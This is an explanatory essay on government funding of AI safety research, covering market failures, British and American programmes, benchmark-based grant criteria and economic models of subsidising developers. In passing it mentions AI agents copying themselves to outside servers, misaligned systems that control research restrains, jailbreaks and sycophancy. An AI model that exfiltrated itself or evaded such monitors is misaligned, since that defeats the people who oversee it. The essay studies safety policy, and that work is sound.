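# Public funding for safe and beneficial AI, and how to attract good teams to it

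## Why governments would pay for safe and beneficial AI

Funding safe and beneficial AI lets a government steer the technology with incentives rather than rules. In the simplest version, the government invites AI projects to take tests of safety and public benefit, and gives those that pass some mix of money, skilled staff and declassified government technology. Because participation is voluntary, the offer must be good enough to attract the best teams, which can earn a great deal elsewhere.

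The money usually comes as a *grant*, which a team must spend on a stated purpose but does not have to repay. Funders can also give *in-kind support*, meaning anything useful other than cash, such as time on a large cluster of chips. A team that accepts funding bears an *opportunity cost*, the value of the best alternative it gives up. Research teams weigh this cost when deciding whether to apply, and gain by applying only when the likely reward, plus whatever the work is worth to them for its own sake, is at least as great as this cost.

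Much of the research that governments want to buy is on *alignment*, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend, without harmful side effects, and to stay under human control. This is difficult because a target can be met in ways nobody wanted. A courier paid only for the number of parcels dropped per hour, for example, may start throwing them over fences. Developers also train AI systems to meet targets, and Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) warn in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* that these targets usually fail to capture everything the developers meant. Safety also includes work outside alignment, such as protecting models from theft and stopping criminals from misusing them.

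### Why a market may pay too little for safety

In advice to the US government, the Institute for Progress (2025), a Washington think tank, considered why taxpayers should fund AI research when private companies already spend enormous sums on it. It distinguished how much money a field receives from what kind of research the money funds. Companies have made models far more capable, but by the think tank's account they have made much less progress on robustness (keeping a model reliable in unfamiliar or hostile conditions) and interpretability (working out what goes on inside it).

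Governments would pay for safe and beneficial AI partly because failures often hurt people who neither sold the product nor bought it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence, points out that companies have less reason to prevent a harm when it is spread across many people, arrives late or is hard to trace. For example, when someone uses an image generator to make fake intimate pictures of a stranger, the stranger suffers the harm. Economists call this a market failure because the company's costs don't include all the harm its product does to society.

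Safety research also benefits companies that didn't pay for it. If a company spends two years finding a dependable way to catch a model that lies, and then publishes it, every rival can use the method the next day. The company has paid the whole cost for a fraction of the gain. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a study of insurance for the most advanced AI, argues that exploratory safety research has this problem and that companies probably do too little of it. The study treats public grants as essential, but it also proposes a law that could partly replace them by making developers buy cover from a shared insurer, which would pay for research on behalf of them all.

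Competition can also discourage AI developers from spending on safety. The Institute for Progress gives the example of computer security. A developer that spent enough to keep out the best state-backed hackers would risk falling behind competitors that did not, even though the public would be better off if they all did. The think tank proposes the same kind of bargain that this whole policy rests on. Government would speed up permits for very large data centres and help finance power plants, and companies that wanted this help would have to commit to strong security.

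Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, looks at the same pressure inside a single laboratory, where safety research, research on stronger models and paying customers all need the same chips. In Gan's reference case they get 5, 50 and 45 percent, respectively, and any increase in safety's share has to come from customers or from work on the next model. In one scenario, a regulator moves chips from customers to safety research, mostly early on. Customers lose about two months' worth of service, and the chance of a catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent. Those percentages depend on risk judgments that Gan feeds into the model, so they are not forecasts. The useful result is that one company's customers lose the service while everybody benefits from the lower risk, so a company acting alone has little commercial reason to make that trade.

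These arguments are all based on incentives, and there is little direct measurement. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concern safety, which shows that the share is small but not how large it should be. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), a research agenda from the US military's research agency, describes the problems on its list as underfunded because they lack an immediate commercial payoff. DARPA is not a neutral source on this, since it was launching a programme to fund work on those problems.

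### How far customers' demand for safety goes

An obvious objection to public funding is that unsafe products lose money. Even the Institute for Progress, which wants public funding, expects more reliable American models to win customers around the world. If that is right, companies will pay for a good deal of safety work without government help.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses a mathematical model of an AI supply chain to work out how strong this pressure is. One company provides a language model, and several competing firms, such as travel agencies, build chatbots on it. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency is fined or its reputation suffers. Accidents become rarer as the provider or the agencies collect more safety data, meaning examples that teach the model how to behave. The provider first decides how much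 safety training to do. It then bargains with each agency over the fee, each agency decides how much training to add, and finally the agencies compete for customers.

Each agency turns out to aim at a certain total amount of safety, whoever supplies it. Call that target T:

T = (βbA ÷ λ)^(1/(1+β))

Here b is how much a shortage of safety data raises the agency's costs, A is how strongly its profit depends on those costs, λ is the price of a unit of safety data, and β is how quickly accidents fall as data accumulates. If the provider's training already contributes an amount S, the agency adds T − S, or nothing if S is larger than T.

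Competition between the agencies generally leads them to spend more on safety than would suit them as a group, because a safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and lets it take business from rivals. The provider may spend too little, because its training benefits every agency, but it bargains with each one separately and receives only part of what they gain. The agencies would together be willing to pay for more training, but separate negotiations never produce that deal.

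A subsidy can close the gap, but it is easy to give it to the wrong party. Suppose, for illustration, that the target is 100, the provider contributes 60 and each agency adds 40. If a grant raises the provider's contribution to 80, each agency cuts its own to 20. The total is still 100, and the taxpayer has paid for work the agencies would have done anyway. A subsidy to the agencies works better because it raises the target T, from 100 to about 141 if β is 1 and the subsidy halves the price of safety data. But if the agencies do no safety work of their own and rely entirely on the provider, only a subsidy to the provider raises the total.

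In Tsoy's model, competition makes AI safer, while the Institute for Progress worries about competition that makes it less safe. They differ because of what the model leaves out. It assumes that extra safety data never makes a product less useful and that no rival can seize the market by releasing first. The agencies in the model care about accidents only to the extent that they lose money from them, and Tsoy sets catastrophic risks aside. The result therefore holds for the everyday errors the model was built around, such as rude or unqualified answers, but gives little reassurance about harm to third parties or harm from rushed releases.

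*Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025), a policy memo for the Federation of American Scientists, makes nearly the same distinction without the mathematics. Companies will fix a chatbot that gives bad service or a driverless car that crashes, because they face complaints and lawsuits. They are less likely to pay for basic research into why models acquire abilities that nobody predicted, or for years of work on defences against foreign states. They also won't readily pay to prevent failures that arise when many AI agents (programs that act on their own) interact and nobody can tell who is at fault. The case for public money is much stronger for these kinds of work than for fixing chatbots that give bad service.

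### Whether officials can choose well

Even if the market leaves a gap, officials may fill it badly. They know less about the research than the people asking them for money, and they have reason to favour well-known applicants because funding a leading university is unlikely to get them into trouble. They may also struggle to tell safety research from capability research, which makes models stronger. Gan notes that outsiders find this harder than detecting and counting computing power.

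Funders can also exclude proposals for administrative convenience without judging their merit. The American programme AI Forge allows each university one proposal per round. If a university submits more, according to the AI Forge website, reviewers evaluate only the first that meets the formal requirements, so they may never read a better one submitted later.

The Institute for Progress responds to doubts about government's role by pointing out that federal money helped to shape solar power, the early internet and genomics. That is fair, but an advocate picked those examples, and a proper test would also count the failures. Tsoy's model suggests a narrower worry, which history does not settle, that an official can choose a competent recipient doing worthwhile work and still change nothing because someone else then does less.

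A government could rely on rules instead of choosing projects to fund. In Tsoy's model, fines and mandatory audits raise safety without subsidies, though they reduce profits and, if too strict, may drive the provider out of the market. Subsidies avoid the loss of profits but cost public money. Fox (2025), in *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment*, gives a political reason to prefer spending. While the public pays little attention to AI, strong rules are hard to pass, but few people oppose research funding. Fox wrote this in March 2025, and the argument weakens as voters take more interest in AI.

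### What governments spend now

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models and funds outside research, leads an international fund called the Alignment Project. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the fund opened in July 2025 with over £15 million and had reached £27 million by its first awards. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and about 60 succeeded. Dividing £27 million by 60 gives an average of roughly £450,000 per project. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to The Alignment Project, which has since closed to applications. Recipients could also get computing credits and advice from AISI's researchers.

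The Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes are among the fund's backers, as are several AI companies. OpenAI's share is £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, according to figures in the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. So companies do sometimes pay for research that their rivals can use, which counts against the most pessimistic version of the market-failure argument.

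In October 2026 the British government added £120 million for AISI as part of a larger package, set out in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). This money supports AISI's testing and research and the development of technical standards, so it differs from a fund that outside teams can apply to. The package also supports beneficial AI, with £165 million for a biosecurity initiative whose new laboratory will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will supply up to £200 million in credits for using their models, so the companies' support in kind could exceed the government's cash. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) also lists a £15 million prize for AI solutions to public policy problems, starting with healthcare.

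The United States has moved more slowly. In July 2025 its AI Action Plan called for a DARPA-led programme on interpretability, robustness against attack, and control (techniques that keep an AI system within the limits its operators set). DARPA runs the resulting programme, AI Forge, with the National Science Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government office for AI testing and standards. Eight leading AI companies helped settle the research questions at a workshop in January 2026, and DARPA published the questions in June. The questions come from national security, but recipients are expected to release their results under open-source licences, so civilian developers should be able to use them too.

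Only American universities and military academies can apply. The first round capped each project's budget at $1.5 million for twelve months of work, with computing power provided in addition. In late August 2026 the programme's website listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects. By late November, sixteen months after the Action Plan called for the programme, AI Forge had moved on to a second round and added a fourth research area, assurance, which concerns how to justify trust in a system. The website still listed no awards.

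The table below compares the main British and American programmes. It includes Safeguarded AI, an older and larger research programme from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared Safeguarded AI with the Alignment Project when the Alignment Project began.

| Programme | Announced | Size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
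| Safeguarded AI (UK) | 2024 | £59 million | Transformer |
| Alignment Project (UK-led, international) | July 2025 | Over £27 million; about 60 grants of £50,000 to £1 million | The Alignment Project |
| AI Forge (US) | June 2026 | Up to $1.5 million per project in the first round, plus computing power | AI Forge |
| Extra funding for AISI (UK) | October 2026 | £120 million | HM Treasury |
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative (UK) | October 2026 | £165 million, plus up to £200 million in company credits | HM Treasury |

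### How the sums compare with private spending

These amounts are small compared with what companies spend. Reuters put the whole British package at about £600 million ($800 million) and noted that Anthropic alone had more than $12 billion in operating expenses in the previous year. At that rate, Anthropic spends the equivalent of the entire Alignment Project, about $36 million, in little more than a day, and AISI's extra £120 million in under five days. Operating expenses cover far more than research, so this comparison overstates the gap in research money, though hardly by enough to change the conclusion.

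The fund looks larger when compared with other funding for alignment. Transformer calculated that Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder in the field, paid for about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight work in 2024, a third of what the Alignment Project later awarded. Fox estimated that the world spent less than $400 million a year on alignment, equal to 0.3 percent of the venture capital that went into AI start-ups in 2024. This is a rough upper limit. Fox started from an estimate of $176 million for charities, companies and universities, added $100 million for government institutes and left a generous margin for error. If the limit is roughly right, a programme that is tiny by the industry's standards can still make a visible difference to the field. Fox calculated that eleven countries could increase the world total almost tenfold by contributing 1 percent of their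 public research spending.

Bengio and colleagues asked for much more in the version of their paper that *Science* published in May 2024. They called on major technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety and ethical use. Practical proposals have stayed well below that. Kraprayoon, for example, suggests that American agencies could begin by moving 5 to 10 percent of their existing AI research funds into such work. Gan's reference laboratory illustrates how far a company might be from a third. It devotes 5 percent of its computing power to safety and 50 percent to developing stronger models, so safety gets about an eleventh of the research total. Raising that share to a third would mean increasing the 5 percent to about 18 and taking the difference from the models that keep the laboratory competitive.

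## Writing criteria for safety and public benefit that can be checked

A criterion works if two assessors who read the same application usually reach the same verdict. The words "safe" and "beneficial" are too vague for this, because almost any AI project can claim to be both. An applicant could argue, for example, that a more accurate model makes fewer dangerous mistakes or that a faster one saves time. Before writing rules, a funder has to decide whether it is testing the topic of the work, the properties of the resulting system or method, or the conduct of the team.

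An assessor can check a project's topic by reading the proposal. The system's properties have to be measured, but the system usually doesn't exist yet, so the assessor can only judge the plan for measuring them. The team's conduct covers security, publication and reporting, and the funder needs promises about these that it can enforce later. One of these tests alone is not enough, because a team can work on a suitable topic and produce only a stronger model, or build a well-behaved system and leave it on a badly protected server.

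### What two safety funders asked for

The Alignment Project, the UK-led fund that has made about 60 awards, defines its scope by topic. AISI's *Our priority research areas* confines the fund to ways of reducing risks from misaligned AI systems. A project must address either how to prevent AI systems from taking actions that endanger collective security, even when they attempt them, or how to design systems that don't attempt such actions.

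The questions are broad, but an assessor can use them to decide whether a project is in scope. A monitor that stops an AI agent from copying itself to an outside server addresses prevention, and a training method that makes agents less likely to try addresses design. A cancer-screening tool addresses neither, even if it saves many lives. On a plain reading, a filter that stops criminals from misusing an obedient model is also out of scope. AISI lists problems by academic discipline, but it also welcomes work within scope on problems it hasn't listed. It refers applicants to the research agendas of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research for ideas. The two questions don't specify how to tell whether a project has worked.

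*Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a call for proposals from the US National Science Foundation and two philanthropic partners, covered systems with a component that learns from data and set six requirements. Applicants had to describe the learning component and why it suits the system, state in plain English what "safe" means, explain why that property matters, and list the conditions under which it holds. For a warehouse robot, "safe" might mean that it never exceeds walking pace within two metres of a person, provided its sensors work and the floor is dry. Applicants also had to supply a technique for establishing how far the system has the property, and validate the technique through rigorous simulation, prototyping and work with actual systems.

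Administrative staff could enforce some of these criteria. Each proposal needed four labelled sections (components, rationale, safety plan and validation), and NSF returned without review any proposal that lacked one. Teams asking for more than $800,000 also had to plan experiments on an actual system. NSF expected to make about nine awards a year for two years, worth $20 million in total, and has announced $10.9 million of awards under the programme.

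The requirements suit a machine with a definite job. They are harder to meet for a general-purpose chatbot, because nobody can list the conditions in which people will use it. But funders can require a claim precise enough to turn out false for any kind of system. They can also apply one of NSF's exclusions, which ruled out projects that increase safety mainly as a by-product of better performance on standard tasks.

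### Rules for the team's conduct

In 2023 the US housing department paid for security cameras to reduce crime in public housing. Reporters then found that some housing officials were using the cameras with facial recognition to track tenants. The department had no rules on this, but it banned automated surveillance in later grants.

Bateyko and Levy (2025), in *One Bad NOFO?*, use this case to show why conditions belong in the original notice, because agencies can rarely add rules after funding begins. To find out how often agencies set such conditions, they collected the full text of 40,514 funding notices posted between 2009 and 2024 by US federal agencies, excluding defence and intelligence bodies. They searched the notices for terms such as "machine learning" and "foundation model", read the 633 matches, and kept the 407 that either funded AI directly or encouraged grantees to use it.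 Only nine of these, about 2 percent, had review criteria or conditions specific to AI, although 25 of the 407 concerned sensitive settings such as policing, education and healthcare.

Most of the nine asked for disclosure or discouraged the use of AI. The Environmental Protection Agency, for instance, refused to fund "black box concepts" such as machine learning under a water-pollution programme. The condition closest to a real check came from the National Institute of Justice, which in 2018 required teams building AI tools against human trafficking to hand over their prototypes for outside auditing at the end of the grant.

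The count of nine is probably too low for the government as a whole. Agencies don't have to upload their full notices to the site that Bateyko and Levy searched, and two of the largest research funders, NSF and the National Institutes of Health, are missing from the data, so the study doesn't cover NSF's detailed safety call. The study is better evidence about agencies that buy or promote AI as part of other work, and those agencies seem to have thought very little about the team's conduct.

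### When safety research makes models stronger

Safety research has a *capability spillover* when it also makes AI systems more powerful. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) gives the best-known example, reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Researchers first developed it as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots far more helpful, and so more valuable.

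Spillover isn't always a reason to reject a project. Companies readily adopt a safety method that also improves the product, because its *safety tax*, the extra cost of making a system safe, is low or even negative. But they would probably have paid for such a method themselves, and a stronger model can create new risks. Funders also have to watch for work that produces only spillover.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tried to measure how often that might happen. The title refers to presenting gains in capability as gains in safety. They gave a few dozen language models twelve standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and combined each model's results into one capability score, using the weighted average that best separates the models. For chat models, the score accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in results. They then ranked the same models on safety benchmarks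 and calculated how closely each ranking matched the capability ranking. A correlation of 100 percent means the two rankings are identical, zero means they are unrelated, and a negative figure means more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising stronger models) | QuALITY | 88.8% |
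| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Quality of conversation | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Avoiding social stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
| Resisting people's attempts to get round safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Not telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

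Ordinary capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average, so by this measure TruthfulQA is more closely tied to general capability than many capability tests are. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined had this problem. They named grant applications as one cause, since researchers can appeal to funders by describing capability work as safety work.

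In their figures, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) was among the properties that did not improve as models became stronger. That makes it a good candidate for public money, and it was a weakness of NSF's call to exclude research on securing systems against adversaries.

A high correlation shows that a benchmark is a poor way to detect progress in safety, but not that the research it was meant to serve is worthless. The data therefore don't support the study's harsher conclusion that alignment theory is a counterproductive guide to research.

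### How the finding has held up

Newer studies also find that some safety properties don't automatically improve with capability, but they give funders less reason to trust any single score. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to use dangerous capabilities, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability. It measured capability with LMArena, a public leaderboard on which users vote for the better of two answers. Ren and colleagues had used an earlier version of that leaderboard as a benchmark of *alignment*, which suggests that researchers haven't settled which benchmarks measure capability and which measure safety. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, reports that training aimed at safety reduced agents' vulnerability much more than general improvement would predict, which is encouraging for funders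 who want to support safety separately.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four safety benchmarks for agents. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model to decide whether records of an agent's behaviour are safe or unsafe. Its headline score, F1, combines how many of the unsafe records the model catches with how often it is right when it gives a warning. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a program that answers "unsafe" every time scores

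F1 = 2π ÷ (1 + π)

In R-Judge π is 0.527, so the program scores 0.69 without reading anything. That beat five of the 21 real models with usable results.

The link with capability depended on the scoring rule too. Scores on a standard knowledge test had a correlation of 0.76 with the F1 score, but only 0.16 with the share of safe records that a model correctly passed. The second correlation had been 0.85 when Wang and colleagues had tested only nine models, so a funder who fixed a rule after those early results would have got it badly wrong. Choosing a different benchmark would not solve the problem. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviewed 40 benchmarks and found that different choices produce contradictory rankings of models.

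Benchmarks can also miss dangers their designers did not anticipate. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 81 percent test only for known risks specified in advance.

### Paying for the part that capability doesn't deliver

The practical rule is to pay for safety progress that general gains in capability would not deliver anyway. Suppose a project changes a model's safety score by ΔS and its capability score by ΔC, and that across current models each extra point of capability normally brings k points of safety. The progress worth paying for is

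D = ΔS − kΔC

If k is 2, a team that raises the safety score by 12 points and capability by 5 has added only 2 safety points beyond the 10 expected from the capability gain alone. A team that raises safety by 8 points without changing capability has added four times as much, even though its total safety gain is smaller. When more capable models behave worse, k is negative, and keeping safety steady as capability rises counts as progress.

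Since k comes from a few dozen models and can shift quickly, a sensible funder would use D to check a team's claims, not to calculate payment. The cleanest evidence comes from applying the method to one fixed model and reporting both scores before and after. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will follow this norm, because they have often ignored similar norms in later work. A funder, unlike the research community, can make the comparison a condition of the grant. Even then, the test won't detect an idea that doesn't change the current model but helps somebody build a much stronger one later.

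The rule also needs an exception for urgent problems. If a fault is hurting people now, a cheap repair may still be worth funding even if larger models will eventually fix it.

### Giving "beneficial" a baseline

Assessors can check a claim of public benefit if it specifies who will gain, which outcome will change and the current level of that outcome. "Reducing missed fractures at these four hospitals from 6 percent to 4 percent" meets this standard, while "improving healthcare with AI" is too vague to test. With the specific claim, assessors can also ask whether hiring another radiologist would achieve the same reduction more cheaply.

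Benchmark scores are a poor substitute for such outcomes. Yu and colleagues suggest estimating how often a model gives harmful answers by multiplying the rate at which it fails to refuse a kind of harmful request by how common that kind is in real conversations. In their example, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku scored similarly on two kinds of test request, refusing 97.8 percent of those about self-harm and 95.1 percent of hateful ones. But hateful requests were nearly three times as common, so the estimated rate of harmful answers to them was about six times as high. A project that slightly improved the refusal of hateful requests could therefore prevent more harmful answers than one that made the refusal of self-harm requests perfect. The calculation ignores how serious each answer is, so an assessor would have to judge that separately.

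### Asking what companies would do anyway

A grant can also be redundant because a company was about to do the same research. In Tsoy's model, subsidised safety work can replace private work. Delaney and colleagues offer a way for funders to look for this before making an award. They sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 into eleven categories. Better use of human feedback accounted for 39 percent of the papers, and interpretability for 24 percent. Multi-agent safety (how AI systems interact) and control (limiting what even a misaligned system can do) had no papers.

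Because companies keep some research private, Delaney and colleagues also considered companies' incentives. For each category, they asked whether the work would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. Multi-agent safety does little for reputation or compliance because blame is so hard to assign. They expected companies to keep neglecting it, along with safety by design, which looks for fundamentally safer ways to build AI, and the study of models that researchers have deliberately made to misbehave.

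A neglected topic isn't necessarily worth funding. Delaney and colleagues don't include a topic's promise in their analysis. They note that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, long a leading advocate of one theoretical approach to safety by design, has moved away from that approach because it no longer expected results in time. A topic can also still be worth funding when companies already work on it heavily. Companies have good reason to develop safety tests, but also some reason to make them easy to pass, so a funder may want independent tests.

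Any such map soon goes out of date. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to take up control research if outsiders showed that it was promising, and the Alignment Project now pays outsiders to do that under its question about prevention. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covered papers from five companies and six universities up to March 2025. Only 4 percent of the companies' papers and 6 percent of the universities' dealt with high-stakes matters in everyday use, such as medical and financial advice, persuasion and misinformation.

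*Whose Safety?* (2026) found that work on robustness, defences, threats and limits on capability grew from 18 to 60 percent of AI safety papers between 2020 and 2025, while agent foundations, the most theoretical branch, fell from 17.6 to 0.6 percent. Because these shares can change so much in five years, a funder should repeat the count before each call and ask applicants to make the case for their own projects in light of it.

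### How narrow the call should be

A funder that knows which problems companies neglect can also specify the solution, or leave that to applicants. The best evidence on that choice comes from the US Air Force, which ran both kinds of competition for small firms at the same time. Its conventional topics were extremely specific, such as a durable, conductive coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. From 2018 it also ran open topics, in which firms could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need.

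*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) studied 2,283 firms that applied to the programme between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an award from it. It compared firms just above the winning score with firms just below it. The two groups should be almost equally good, so any later difference between them probably comes from the award.

Winning an open award raised a firm's chance of a later military contract outside the programme by 11.4 percentage points, against a sample average of about 17 percent. It also raised the chance of venture capital investment by 12 points and the chance of a patent by 8.9 points. Conventional awards had no positive effect on any of these outcomes, although they were worth about $150,000, compared with $50,000 for open awards. Their only clear effect was to make firms more likely to win further awards from the same programme, which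 the military regards as a sign of dependence.

Firms that applied to open topics tended to be smaller than those that applied to conventional ones, less likely to have had defence contracts and more likely to be in places like Silicon Valley. To check whether these differences explained the result, Howell and colleagues looked at firms that had previously applied to conventional topics, and found that open awards helped them too. They also used software to rate how specific each conventional topic was, and found that awards under the less specific ones did increase patenting.

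Two things limit the lesson for AI safety. Part of the attraction of an open award was the prospect of selling to the Air Force afterwards, and most safety research has no such large potential customer. The measures of success were also commercial, and in a safety programme a rush of venture capital might be a sign of capability spillover. The reason openness worked does seem to transfer. Firms knew of possibilities the officials had never heard of, which is at least as likely in AI. This favours a call that accepts a wide range of methods but is strict about evidence, roughly the Alignment Project's scope with NSF's demands for proof. Such a call would draw more applications, many of them irrelevant.

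### Keeping criteria steady when politics changes

In 2024 the US health department asked applicants for one AI grant to show that they were familiar with the safety principles in President Biden's executive order on AI. President Trump rescinded the order early in 2025. A criterion that refers to a government's current policy can become outdated before the research is finished, but a requirement to state a safety claim and test it doesn't depend on who is in office. Changes of government don't explain the general shortage of safety conditions on grants, since the main federal rules on AI risk left grants out under both presidents, as Bateyko and Levy point out.

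Publishing the criteria, and the reasons for any change to them, makes political interference easier to see. It also helps honest applicants know what counts. Bateyko and Levy describe notices that scatter requirements through the programme description but omit them from the judging criteria, leaving applicants to guess. The drawback is that people can tailor their work to a published test, as with the program that always answers "unsafe". A funder can limit this by publishing the rule but keeping the test questions secret.

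Outside assessors can supply expertise that officials lack. The US State Department restricted AI projects in one programme partly because it had nobody qualified to evaluate them. But outside assessors tend to favour research that is popular in their field. A panel of safety researchers chosen in 2025 would have come from a field that had almost stopped publishing on agent foundations, and might have marked down a proposal on the topic for being unusual.

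Having assessors score separately also protects the result. Three government evaluators did so in the Air Force competitions, and no single evaluator could easily have steered the result, since 81 percent of applicants had at least one part-score that conflicted with the final decision.

### A sample set of criteria

The sample below is for a call that is open to different methods. It requires most measurements only after the award, because every document a funder demands at the start adds to the *application cost*, which losing teams never recover.

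| Test | Criterion | Evidence that would satisfy it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | The project tackles a specific way in which AI could cause serious harm | A paragraph naming the failure, who would suffer and how the work would make it rarer | Application |
| Topic | Companies are unlikely to do the work soon, or the public needs an independent version | A search of company papers from the past year, with short answers on reputation, regulation and usefulness | Application |
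| Benefit | Identifiable people will be better off | The outcome that should change, its present level with a source, and a target | Application |
| Properties | The safety claim is precise enough to turn out false | The claim in plain English, the conditions under which it holds and a result that would refute it | Application |
| Properties | Safety improves by more than extra capability would explain | Safety and capability scores for one fixed model, before and after, beside figures for current models | Final report |
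| Properties | A trivial strategy cannot earn a good score | Results for a program that always refuses or always warns, and a second scoring rule | Final report |
| Properties | The method works outside the team's own tests | An outside assessor's results on unseen questions; for large grants, a trial on a working system | Final report |
| Conduct | The team protects dangerous models and data | A named person in charge, a list of who has access and an outside security check | Before risky work starts |
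| Conduct | The public can use the results | A release date for papers, code and data, with reasons for withholding anything | Application, then final report |
| Conduct | The funder hears about serious problems | A signed duty to report incidents by a fixed deadline and to hand over prototypes for audit | Grant agreement |

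## Choosing between AI developers, universities and independent safety teams

A frontier developer (a company that builds the most advanced AI models), a university, a non-profit and a start-up could all submit proposals that meet these criteria. They differ in what they can do and in how a grant changes their behaviour. A mathematics department will probably spend a safety research grant on that research. A developer in a commercial race may do the research but also move some of its own staff and chips to its next product.

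### What each kind of team can do

Developers' great advantage is that they have the models. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which announced the company's grant to the Alignment Project, argues that frontier developers are unusually well placed to do research that needs the newest models and a lot of computing power. OpenAI also wants safety work to be closely tied to building and releasing models, which is difficult for outsiders who first see a model on its release day.

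OpenAI accepts that companies have no advantage in many kinds of research. It wants outside teams to explore theoretical ideas that fit no company's plans, especially those that would still matter if today's main methods stop working as models improve. The Alignment Project's subjects range from computational complexity to cognitive science and cryptography, and universities already employ specialists in all of them. One funded project, as the AI Security Institute describes it, will test whether a more predictable training method can steer a model towards complex, aligned solutions and away from simpler, misaligned ones. A company about to release a model has little reason to rebuild its training around an idea like that.

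A non-profit can take on a single long project that is too big for a university department. The best-known example is LawZero, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in Montréal in June 2025. It is building Scientist AI, a system meant to monitor AI agents and stop them from doing harm. According to The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*, Scientist AI will have no memory or goals of its own. LawZero also hopes to speed up scientific discovery with AI that doesn't act independently.

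LawZero reportedly started with about US$30 million from donors and later won a grant from the Gates Foundation. Its public funding came from a diplomatic agreement. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) named LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation in February 2026, and in September the two governments promised it money. News reports gave the sum as C$300 million, but LawZero (2026) said it was "up to" that amount. Even a large part of that sum would exceed the Alignment Project's whole budget, which is spread over about 60 projects. The governments would therefore lose much more if Scientist AI turned out to be a dead end than if any one of those projects did.

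Start-ups can turn a safety method into something that developers buy. The AI Security Institute offers teams in the Alignment Project access to venture capital for this purpose. But a firm selling safeguards depends on its customers, who are often the companies whose systems it is supposed to restrain.

### What happens when a funder helps one developer

Tsoy's model of the chatbot market treats competing firms as identical, so it can't help a funder choose between them. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that differ. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between improving its system's performance and making the system safe. A funder can lower the price of computing power for all developers or for just one.

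If a developer uses an amount Y of computing power on performance, its performance G is

G = B × Y^β

If it uses an amount X on safety, its level of safety S is

S = (A × X^α) ÷ G^θ

B and A measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work, and β and α measure how quickly results grow as it adds computing power. Dividing by G^θ reflects the idea that more powerful systems are harder to make safe, and a high θ means a large safety tax. S is the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster, so an S of 9 means a 90% chance of avoiding one.

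The two developers then compete for a prize, and developer 1's chance of winning is its share of total performance:

G₁ ÷ (G₁ + G₂)

The winner collects the prize only if there is no disaster. If there is one, both developers suffer a loss. In the main version of the model either developer can cause the disaster, and in a second version only the winner can. Jensen and colleagues used a computer to find the point at which neither developer could do better by changing its spending.

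The first of four findings is that, when the developers are identical and pay the same price, cheaper computing power makes a disaster less likely only if θ is below α ÷ β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and both developers get four times as much computing power and divide it as before. If θ is 2, the odds of avoiding disaster halve, because the systems become dangerous faster than the extra safety work can compensate. If θ is 0.5, the odds improve by about 41 percent.

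A large enough subsidy to a single developer can make disaster as unlikely as the funder wants. The developer's rivals become practically unable to compete, so the developer can stop worrying about performance and spend on safety. A smaller subsidy can have the opposite effect, because it gives the developer more power without ending the race.

When one developer is better at producing performance, whom to subsidise depends on the safety tax (θ). If the tax is fairly high, it is better to subsidise the stronger developer, since a comfortable lead reduces the pressure to cut corners. If the tax is very high, it is best to subsidise neither. But if it is low and either developer can cause a disaster, it is better to subsidise the weaker one, because a widening gap would push it to neglect safety.

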